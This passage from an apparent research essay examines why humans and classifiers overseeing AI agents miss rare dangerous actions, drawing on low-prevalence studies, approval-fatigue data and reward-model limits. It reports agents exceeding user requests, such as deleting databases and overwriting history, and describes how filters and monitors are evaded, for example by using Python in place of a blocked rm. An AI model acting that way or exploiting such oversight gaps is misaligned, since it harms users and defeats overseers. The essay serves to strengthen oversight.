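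Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), reply that they never set out to measure accuracy on very unlikely events. The US intelligence agencies that paid for their research wanted better forecasts of near-term events, such as whether a government would fall within the year. Experts chose questions that seemed to have a 10% to 90% chance of being answered yes. On more than 400 of these, superforecasters' average Brier scores were 25% to 70% better than those of comparison groups. Tetlock and colleagues accept that such gains should shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and say that nobody knows how rare events must be before the gains stop being useful.

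They also accept that forecasts of rare events need other scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. But this would help less than one might hope. Mistaking a 50% chance for 60% would still add more than 50 times as much to the average penalty as mistaking a 1 in 10,000 chance for 1 in 1,000,000, even if the first mistake concerns $1,000 and the second $1 billion.

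Tetlock and colleagues have a stronger argument about what we should do instead. Taleb favours precaution against disasters that could spread through a whole system, but he agrees that some supposed dangers are frivolous. To decide which ones to ignore, he needs at least a rough idea of their probability. Otherwise, anyone who could imagine a worst case could block a new technology; their example is the Large Hadron Collider. Tetlock and colleagues also ask what a US president might have done in 2019 if early warnings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

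Taleb and colleagues show that knowing the probability that a loss will pass a threshold is not enough to work out the expected loss. But they go too far in saying that being good at predicting whether a loss will pass the threshold "provides no information" about the expected loss. If the average size of losses above the threshold stays the same, a tenfold error in the probability produces a tenfold error in the expected loss.

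Their objection is also weaker for human extinction, which doesn't vary in size. It applies much more strongly to the tournament's questions about "catastrophe", which meant an event that kills one person in ten or more worldwide in the space of five years. Superforecasters gave this a 9% chance by 2100 and experts 20%, but a disaster that kills 800 million people and one that kills 7 billion would count equally.

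Which problem matters more depends on the risk. For unprecedented disasters, uncertainty about the probability can be far larger than the fourfold difference between the two reviewers, since changing the question changed the public's estimates by a factor of 600,000. For familiar accidents such as deleted data, a company with good records may know fairly well how often losses pass $10,000, but it could still be badly wrong about how large the worst losses will be.

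## Noticing dangerous cases that are rare

A reviewer has to notice that a loss is possible before they can estimate how likely or how large it is. It did not occur to Grigorev that the command could delete his database, so he did not weigh the chance of losing it. Psychologists have studied such oversights mainly through visual search, in which people look for a target, such as a gun in an X-ray of a suitcase, and say whether it is there.

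People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner varied how often the target appeared in an artificial baggage-screening task. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

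People may miss even rarer targets much more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players seemed to respond to how common each item was, not just to how common illegal items were overall. A reviewer who regularly catches leaked passwords could therefore still overlook a kind of danger that rarely comes up.

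### Cancers in the normal workload

*If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested professionals who believed they were reading real patients' mammograms, unlike students in a laboratory, whose misses harm nobody. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, half showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. They added them slowly enough that only about 1% of all the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers.

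The laboratory also differed from the clinic in that the six radiologists knew they were in a study, and people may look harder at images when they know someone is checking. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where a patient's life seemed to be at stake. They could not separate the effect of rarity from the effect of being studied by putting cancer in half of the clinic's cases, because the radiologists would have noticed at once. The 30% figure doesn't apply to cancers in general, since some of the images were earlier scans on which a radiologist had originally seen nothing wrong.

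Still, this is the most relevant evidence for people who oversee dangerous systems. It suggests that neither expertise nor high stakes are enough to prevent the effect.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

People can miss a danger because they can't tell it from a harmless case, or because they have some suspicion but want more evidence before they object. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Sensitivity is how well a judge can tell targets from non-targets. The criterion is how much evidence the judge demands before reporting a target. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate *H*, which is the share of targets that the judge reports, and the false-alarm rate *F*, which is the share of non-targets that the judge wrongly reports:

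sensitivity *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

criterion *c* = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] / 2

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A positive *c* means the judge leans towards saying there is no target.

Suppose every command arouses some level of suspicion in a reviewer. The level averages 0 for harmless commands and 2 for dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The reviewer refuses any command that arouses more than a certain amount:

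| Suspicion needed to refuse | Dangerous commands missed | Harmless commands refused | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% | 2 | 2.3 |

The reviewer is equally good at telling the commands apart in all three rows. The change in criterion alone raises the miss rate from 16% to 90%.

The bottom row is the policy that makes the fewest wrong decisions when 1 in 100 commands is dangerous. Out of 10,000 commands, the reviewer would approve 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and refuse about five harmless ones. With the policy in the top row, they would approve only 16 dangerous commands but refuse almost 1,600 harmless ones. So a reviewer who considers all mistakes equally bad should accept missing most of the dangerous commands. But if approving a dangerous command is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the top row is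 best. If it is even worse than that, the reviewer should refuse more commands still.

Evans and colleagues similarly think the low-prevalence effect is usually sensible in everyday life, since a light in the sky is probably not a flying saucer, but may not be in cancer screening. Rarity is a good reason to demand more evidence, but high stakes are a good reason to demand less, and a reviewer who considers only rarity will miss too many of the worst outcomes.

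### How much of the effect is the criterion

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's performance when 1% to 30% of trials contained a target with their performance when 40% to 60% did. People demanded more evidence when targets were rare, which appears as a negative difference in criterion. Measured in standard deviations, the difference (Hedges' *g*) was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), which is very large by the standards of psychology. Sensitivity may have been slightly lower when targets were rare, but there may have been no difference (*g* = 0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). Professionals and novices did not differ significantly.

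The true shift is probably smaller than 1.80. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which often happens when journals publish striking results and reject dull ones. Caruso and colleagues also could not get usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 results that met their conditions.

Few of the studies went below 1%, so they provide little evidence about dangers that occur once in 10,000 cases. The criterion moved by about 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in how common targets were. If the relationship stayed linear below 1%, going from 1% to 0.01% would add only about 0.05 standard deviations. However, the players found 27% of the rarest illegal items, which suggests that it doesn't stay linear.

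If the criterion explains most of the effect, people may miss rare dangers that they are able to recognise. More training in recognising dangerous commands might then achieve little, while persuading reviewers to refuse on weaker evidence could achieve a lot. Better information can change both sensitivity and the criterion. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, for example, the display that spelled out the combined effect of an agent's steps raised sensitivity from about 1.3 to 1.8 and lowered the criterion from about 0.8 to 0.2, by our calculation from the overall approval rates.

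The radiologists' results don't fit this explanation as well. If their criterion were the only thing that had differed, the rise in misses from 12% to 30% should have come with a fall in false alarms from 27% to about 10%. False alarms fell only to 20%, so radiologists in the clinic wrongly flagged ten of the 50 healthy cases instead of the predicted five. That difference could be chance, but they may also have been somewhat worse at telling the cases apart.

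People also miss targets because they never look at them. Kunar describes evidence that people stop searching sooner when targets are rare. In an eye-tracking experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students normally missed 32% of rare targets, and in more than half of those cases their eyes had never settled on the target. Similarly, a developer who approves a script without opening it has seen none of the evidence that might have made them suspicious. Asking the developer to refuse on weaker evidence would not help unless they also looked for longer.

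### When the category widens instead

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people can apply a label more broadly as the things it describes become rarer. This contrasts with the evidence so far, which suggests that people will overlook harmful outputs as these become rarer. The researchers showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue.

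The effect still appeared when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become less common, and when they asked students to be consistent. Offering $10 to the five most consistent people reduced it but did not remove it. It also appeared in other kinds of judgement. When threatening faces became rare, people judged more of the neutral ones to be threatening. When people played members of an ethics board and clearly unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

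None of these tasks had a correct answer, so it isn't obvious that anyone made a mistake. A company might want its standards to rise as its AI systems improve. But if it counts harmful outputs each month to see whether a system is getting safer, and its reviewers' idea of "harmful" keeps widening, it will underestimate any improvement.

Feedback seems to explain much of the difference between the two findings. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), 51 people judged the dots twice, once with feedback after every answer on whether it was right and once without. As blue dots became rarer, people said "blue" less readily with feedback and more readily without it.

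The researchers suggest that people are trying to correct themselves in both cases. Without feedback, people notice that they keep saying "not blue", suspect that they have become too strict, and relax their standard. With feedback, they see that many of their mistakes are false alarms, which is bound to happen when most dots are not blue, so they tighten their standard. Consistent with this, Caruso and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that the shift towards demanding more evidence was 0.97 standard deviations larger in studies that gave feedback after every trial, although the confidence interval was wide, from 0.08 to 1.86.

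But removing feedback does not always widen the category. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) asked people to find a letter T among Ls when either 80% or 20% of displays contained a T. People who got feedback missed more of the targets when they were rarer. A different group, who got no feedback, missed about the same share in both conditions but raised more false alarms when targets were rarer. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) had medical professionals and novices look for abnormal blood cells that can indicate leukaemia. Both groups demanded more evidence as the cells became rarer if they got feedback, but changed little or not at all if they didn't.

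Nobody told the radiologists after each mammogram whether they had been right, so they probably missed cancers because they already knew cancer was rare. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe cite an earlier experiment in which people showed the low-prevalence effect without any feedback, because they had been told how common the abnormal cells were.

It is therefore hard to predict what people who review AI systems will do. They seldom learn what they missed, which on its own might lead them to see danger in more and more harmless cases. But most of them know that dangerous commands are rare, as the radiologists knew about cancer. Their feedback is also lopsided. If they refuse a harmless command, they soon find out because the work stops, but a data leak they approved may never come to light. In 2021, Lyu and colleagues noted that nobody knew what effect such incomplete feedback has, so it would need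 to be tested.

Developers who approve an agent's commands seem more likely to demand too much evidence before judging a command dangerous, because their situation is closer to the radiologists'. People who rate chatbot answers as offensive or harmless have no clear standard and may not know how common offensive answers should be, so they seem more likely to widen their definition of "offensive".

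### Attempts to reduce the misses

Many obvious remedies have failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including making people wait before they answer, showing them which parts of the display they have not yet looked at, and filming them while they search. Filming helped people find more targets overall, but they were still just as much worse at finding rare targets than common ones.

The effect disappeared when researchers asked people to pick the item that looked most like a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. People often picked the real target, but they also had to pick something when there was no target. When other researchers added a second question, asking whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back. The raters in *DisaBench* likewise found ranking easier than saying yes or no.

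Another remedy is to make targets temporarily common. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues interrupted a long search for rare guns and knives with a short burst of trials in which half the images contained a weapon and people received feedback on their answers. Afterwards, people found more of the rare weapons but also raised more false alarms. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, interpret this as a shift in criterion without an improvement in sensitivity. The same thing happened when experimenters falsely told people that they had missed a target on 20% of the trials where they had correctly reported none. Reviewers who discovered that their feedback was false would probably stop trusting it.

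Becker and colleagues scattered the extra targets through the task instead. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one version, they mixed in 50 "probe" displays, each containing a T, which they circled after the student answered. Students found more of the real targets with probes than without, and about as many as with a burst. In a later experiment, probes raised the share of targets found from 68.7% to 74.4%.

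Probes look better than the earlier bursts because false alarms did not increase. But the students hardly ever raised a false alarm with or without probes, and a T is easy to tell from an L once someone looks at it. Ambiguous commands would be a harder test of whether probes increase false alarms.

The benefit was also narrow. Students who had to look for both Ts and Os, but whose probes all contained the same letter, got no better at finding the other one. Fake database deletions might therefore help reviewers notice real deletions but not data leaks. The probes need not be exact copies of the real targets, since the guns and knives in the 2007 bursts differed from those in the rest of the task. But probes, like Bainbridge's simulators, can't cover unknown dangers.

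Airports in many countries already do something similar, using software that projects fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards that they were fake. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted the system detected more threats than those that had not, though the detailed performance data are secret. In medicine, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

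Probes could also take up a lot of reviewers' time. Becker and colleagues raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25% in their first experiment. If 1 in 10,000 commands is dangerous, reaching 25% would take about 3,300 fake dangerous commands for every 10,000 real commands. Adding 100 fakes would be more practical, but it would raise the share only to about 1%, the level at which people in the 2005 experiment missed 30% of targets.

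A company could instead choose its reviewers more carefully. Peltier and Becker gave 141 students a search task in which half the displays contained a target and another in which 10% did. Students who did well on the first tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.67. This suggests that a short test full of simulated dangers could help identify people who are good at finding rare ones. But the test would overstate how many rare dangers they would catch. The students' average score, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, was 0.56 when targets were common and 0.40 when they were rare.

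## People approving the actions of AI agents

Someone who approves an agent's command often sees only the command, whereas a radiologist can look at the whole mammogram. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asked it to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in one file. Codex asked permission to run a dense script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched the result for both words. The user could also tell Codex not to ask again about `sed -i`, the command that edits the file. A user who could not read the script could not tell that it would change only one word.

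To judge such a request, a reviewer needs to know what the user allowed, what the command will do, and how the agent's earlier steps affect the result. Grigorev, for example, had missed that the agent had earlier unpacked the old state file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that reviewers must follow the agent's plan and foresee side effects, usually while trying to do their own work.

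A prompt can supply the missing information, but people need time to read it. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 43% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's steps. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 39 seconds with the log. The display that spelled out the combined effect of the steps had the lowest rate of unsafe approvals and took 33 seconds. Someone who handles 100 requests a day would spend about 27 minutes on them with conventional prompts and 55 minutes with that display.

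### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. In 158 cases the harm was confirmed, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses. The researchers concluded that user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, the agent ran with automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not give the user enough information, with a few reports in both groups.

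In most of the 105 cases, the user had already agreed to all commands, so nobody misjudged a particular one. The researchers attribute this to approval fatigue, the habit of accepting requests without examining them after seeing many. A session can produce hundreds of prompts, and some users eventually turn them off. This explanation is plausible, but other users may turn them off on the first day just to work faster.

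The reports are good evidence of how approval fails, but not of how often, because people don't post about commands they refused or commands that did no harm. Automatic approval featured in 28% of the reports. To know whether it makes accidents more likely, we would also need to know how common it is when nothing goes wrong. Anthropic says that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. If these figures were comparable, they would suggest that automatic approval has little effect on the likelihood of accidents, but they cover different products and periods.

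Public reports probably also favour dramatic losses. Of the reports that showed whether the user recovered the files, 40% described permanent damage, but someone who restored a file in two minutes had little reason to write about it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) draws on a larger collection of 695 incidents, including some that an approval step would have missed, but a collection of accidents doesn't show how often they happen.

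### How often people catch a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts, and in August 2026 Anthropic gave a figure of 97%. But when the agent presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic thinks this contrast shows that many people approve commands by reflex. It may be right, but users can also reject a plan because they want something different, and a careful reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless.

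Developers may be putting their effort into other kinds of oversight. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. But Mitchell and colleagues say such developers tend to assume that the agent will follow its plan.

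A better test is to show people a command known to be dangerous. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than most developers, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. Fatigue may not fully explain the decline during sessions, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

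People did much better in a study with fewer requests and plainer descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 people whose approval was needed for every action blocked 60% of those seven. Some of the seven were harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, so the 60% does not measure how often people catch dangerous actions.

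Checking finished work doesn't seem easy either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 such faults. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

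A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one faultless task in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found similar overconfidence in small studies of an agent that browses the web. In one, people used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. In another, 12 people tried a new display. It helped them find errors faster but made little difference to their accuracy, and they were more confident when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed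 a reasonable process.

### Attention as a limited budget

If each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, asking about more actions could let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of this. An agent proposes 125 actions, 83 of which Turan labelled as needing approval or blocking. Software gives each action a risk score, sends those above a threshold to a person and lets the others run. The person's chance of catching a dangerous action depends on *n*, the number of requests they have already reviewed, and on their capacity *C*:

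chance of catching it = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests catches every dangerous action in the first 25. Their chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each further request, until it reaches 20% at 65 requests. It stays at that level, as if they were approving almost everything by reflex.

With a high threshold, the software lets dangerous actions run without asking anyone. With a low one, it sends so many harmless actions that the reviewer is already tired when some of the dangerous ones arrive. The best threshold lies in between:

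| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent at the best threshold | Dangerous actions let through at the best threshold | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Nobody tested the model on people. Turan chose the fatigue formula and acknowledges that the result follows from it. The three "reviewers" who labelled the actions to see how much opinions differed were AI personas.

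Unlike the reviewer in the model, the testers in the Anthropic study missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. If they had stayed as alert as they were then, they would have caught about 17% overall instead of 13.6%. Fatigue within the session was therefore a small part of the problem, though the testers may have developed a habit of approving everything through their ordinary work.

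Asking reviewers about fewer actions can help only if the software leaves out mostly harmless ones. If it chose actions at random, then under Turan's assumptions reviewers would always catch more dangerous actions by reviewing more, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one in five.

### Paying people to stay alert

A company could pay reviewers to concentrate, but this may cost more as AI improves. Knowledge at Wharton describes this argument, made by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school.

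Suppose checking an output properly takes effort worth 50 cents to the reviewer, and the company pays only when the final result is correct. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, a careless reviewer loses one payment in ten, so the payment must be at least $5 per output to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong one time in 1,000, a careless reviewer loses only one payment in 1,000, so the payment must be at least $500.

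If each uncaught error costs the company $10,000 and one output in 1,000 contains an error, a proper check prevents an average loss of $10 for 50 cents' worth of effort. The check is worth doing, but the company won't pay $500 for it. Bastani and Cachon think organisations in this position may delay using better AI, accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people alert.

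Other ways of paying people would be cheaper. A company that could confirm each catch might offer $500 per error caught, which averages 50 cents per output. But a reviewer would have to check about 1,000 outputs for each bonus and might give up. Planted errors, like the probes in visual search, would make the rewards more frequent. If 1 output in 20 contained a planted error, a $10 bonus for catching each one would also average 50 cents per output. Reviewers would have to be unable to tell planted errors from real ones.

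In this example, the required payment depends on how rare errors are, not on how much they cost. Higher stakes make the company more willing to pay, and paying $500 per output would be worth it if each error cost more than $500,000. The argument also applies mainly to employees who check other people's work. Grigorev already had a strong incentive to be careful because the database was his own.

### Which failures get worse as stakes rise

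Reviewers can fail because they get too many requests, encounter danger too rarely to expect it, can't see an action's consequences, or misjudge how bad those consequences are. Studies rarely separate these causes, and only some of them are closely related to the size of the harm.

Fatigue depends on how many requests a person has reviewed. A developer who has approved 200 trivial commands is just as tired whether the next one could delete a test file or a company's only database. A careless approval would do more damage in the second case but is no less likely.

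The worst accidents are usually the rarest, and people miss a larger share of rare targets, so stakes are indirectly linked to how reliably people judge. Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Yan could measure the effect of rarity, because people should have questioned half the requests in one study and seven of 18 in the other. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to real work and may help explain why they did so much worse.

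The consequences of an agent's action don't necessarily get harder to see as they get larger. The command that deletes a test database may look exactly like the one that deletes the real database, in which case a reviewer who sees only the command will approve both equally often. Large harms may be harder to see if they involve more systems or steps, but a short command can also do enormous damage.

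Misjudged severity is the cause most directly tied to stakes, but there is little evidence about it from studies of agents. The people in Yan's study paid some attention to consequences. Of the 34 who decided on each action individually, 88% let the assistant phone the airport, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Yet four very different actions each got 12 approvals from this group: buying $12 of travel insurance, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading bank transactions and reading private messages. The equal numbers may not reflect a mistake, because some people care little about an old timesheet or their privacy. All four actions were also minor compared with the loss of a company's data.

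Anthropic used an AI model to grade the severity of harm in real sessions, counting harm as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions that its safety checks had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with an automated check contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. People evidently let serious harms through, but we can't tell from these figures whether they miss them more often than minor ones.

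### Asking only about serious actions

Many designers would deal with approval fatigue by asking people to approve only the actions that are irreversible or could do a lot of damage. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much harm they could do. The system blocks forbidden actions, runs low-risk ones automatically and asks a person about the rest.

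In theory, there is a strong case for asking people to approve just the irreversible actions. Only about 0.8% of the agent actions in Anthropic's earlier analysis appeared irreversible. A developer who now approves 100 actions a day at 16 seconds each would have about one to review, and could spend almost half an hour on it. Dangerous requests would also make up a larger share of what developers saw, so they would be more likely to expect one.

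The one direct test among these studies was less encouraging. In Yan's study, an AI model had already approved eight harmless actions for 44 of the people, leaving them ten to judge, including all seven that went too far. They blocked 54% of those seven, compared with 60% among people who judged all 18 actions. Seeing fewer requests evidently didn't make people more critical of the ones they saw. Selection might still help people who face hundreds of requests, since 18 are probably too few to tire anyone.

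Another 35 people set rules in advance for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. For each, they could allow the action, forbid it or have the assistant ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the excessive actions when asked. Overall, they blocked only 40% of excessive actions. Yan added some of these people after random assignment had ended, so the comparison with the other groups is less reliable.

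The main objection to selective approval is that someone must first identify the serious actions. A list of dangerous commands is easy to get around, even by accident. An agent that cannot use `rm` to delete a file can delete it with a line of Python. In 52 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a filter had checked the wording of a command but not its effect.

AI classifiers can take more of the context into account, but they also make mistakes. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. One user, for example, had asked Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes, which did not authorise it to overwrite the project's history. A more cautious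 version missed 6.6%, but flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions instead of 0.4%.

Even with the less cautious version, dangerous commands would be rare among the requests a person reviews. If 1 in 10,000 commands were dangerous and the classifier sent every command it flagged to a person, about 1 in 50 of those requests would be dangerous. That is a far higher share than without the classifier, but people in visual search experiments miss many targets that are similarly rare.

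Showing people every action would do little to catch the classifier's mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, a later version of the automated check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. The objection is therefore more a reason to improve the classifier than to ask people about everything. It is stronger for unfamiliar dangers, which developers may not have thought to include in their tests.

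Requiring approval only for irreversible actions also doesn't reveal their hidden consequences. Any sensible list of such actions would include `terraform destroy`, but Grigorev already knew the agent was about to run it.

Another approach is to make more actions reversible, so that fewer need approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents a system that holds back an agent's changes to files until the user has reviewed them. The agent can undo its own mistakes and needs advance approval only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. But the system can't recall an email or restore a database on someone else's servers, so it would not have saved Grigorev's database.

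## Training reward models on human judgements of extreme outcomes

A rating used in training can affect everything a system does afterwards, whereas approving a command affects only one action. Developers combine many thousands of ratings, so many of the raters' mistakes cancel out. But the usual training method records only which answer people prefer, not how much better it is, and this turns even random mistakes into a bias about extreme outcomes.

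### What a comparison records

A reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. Developers usually fit the scores to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*rA* − *rB*)))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other depends only on the gap between their scores. If the gap is 0, the chance is 50%. A gap of 5 implies that a rater will prefer the lower-scoring answer about once in 150 comparisons, and a gap of 10 about once in 22,000.

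The reward gap between two answers reflects how consistently people prefer one to the other, not how much better it is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) objects that the formula gives two improvements equal importance if people choose them equally often, even when one matters far more. For example, two answers about painkillers might differ only in a spelling mistake, while another two differ because one recommends a fatal dose. If 99% of raters choose the better answer in each pair, both gaps are 4.6.

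Occasional slips make this worse. Suppose raters press the wrong button in 5% of comparisons, whatever the answers are about:

| True gap | Contrary labels without slips | Contrary labels with slips | Gap the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 29% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 5.6% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.0% | 2.9 |

The slips are random and as common for spelling mistakes as for fatal doses, yet they shrink a gap of 1 by 11% and a gap of 10 by 71%. The learned gap can't exceed about 2.9, the natural logarithm of 95/5, however grave the harm. If raters slipped 25% of the time, the limit would be 1.1. Raters who judge every case equally well can therefore produce a reward model that is least accurate about the worst cases.

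Developers could correct for the slips if they knew how common they were. But to tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 10, they would have to distinguish a 5.6% rate of contrary labels from a 5.0% rate. That would take thousands of labels for the same pair of answers, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* points out that real datasets typically contain only one label per pair.

The limit applies only to answers that people compare directly. If raters compare a good answer with a rude one, and the rude one with a deadly one, the two gaps can add up to 5.9. The total then depends on how many intermediate answers happened to be in the data, not on how many people would die.

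This matters when training trades one fault against another, but not when a system only has to pick the better of two known answers, since it then needs only their order. Suppose one version of a medical chatbot is curt in 10% of its answers, and another recommends a dangerous dose in 1%. If each fault lowers an answer's score by 2.9 points, curtness lowers the average score by 0.29 and dangerous doses lower it by 0.029. Training therefore favours the dangerous version, although no rater made that judgement and almost any of them would have rejected it if asked.

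### Rare failures and inflated scores

Dangerous answers are also rare in the data. If 1 in 100,000 answers is dangerous, a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, with two answers in each, will contain about two dangerous ones.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, showed how hard it is to find such failures by testing at random. One agent had to keep a simulated human body upright. After 300,000 practice runs, it fell about once in 110,000 attempts, so even a long test could easily have missed the problem.

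Uesato and colleagues found the agent's falls much faster by predicting which starting positions were dangerous, using records of earlier versions that fell more often. This cut the median number of attempts needed to find a fall from 110,000 to 33. A chatbot developer could similarly collect dangerous answers from weaker models and have people rate them. The approach depends on the finished system failing in similar ways to the weaker ones, so it helps least with new kinds of danger.

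Selecting answers by their scores also causes a problem. An answer may score very high because it is very good or because the reward model overrates it. The harder training pushes for high scores, the more overrated answers it tends to find, as happened with the robotic hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

The effect is easiest to see in "best-of-N" selection, in which a system writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, point out that with 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1% about half the time. A reward model could badly misjudge that 1% and still do well on a test of average accuracy. Random errors don't cancel out here, because selection favours answers whose scores are too high by chance.

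### Catastrophic Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Developers usually guard against this by penalising the trained system for moving too far from the original model. They measure this distance with the KL divergence, which is large when the trained system often gives answers that the original would almost never give.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether this penalty is enough. They treat the reward model's score as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. Whether the penalty is enough depends mainly on whether the error has a heavy tail, which they define as the probability of very large errors falling more slowly than any exponential curve.

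If the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, a system can reach an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from that model stays arbitrarily close to zero, by giving a few answers with enormous scores. The comparison below covers two cases in which a system raises its average score by at least 10 points. In the heavy-tailed case, the original model's chance of scoring above *t* is 1/*t*³. In the other case, its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

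| How the system gains the points | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 answers scores over 1,000 | 0.15 | about 5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 answers scores over 100,000 | 0.0024 | about 500,000 |

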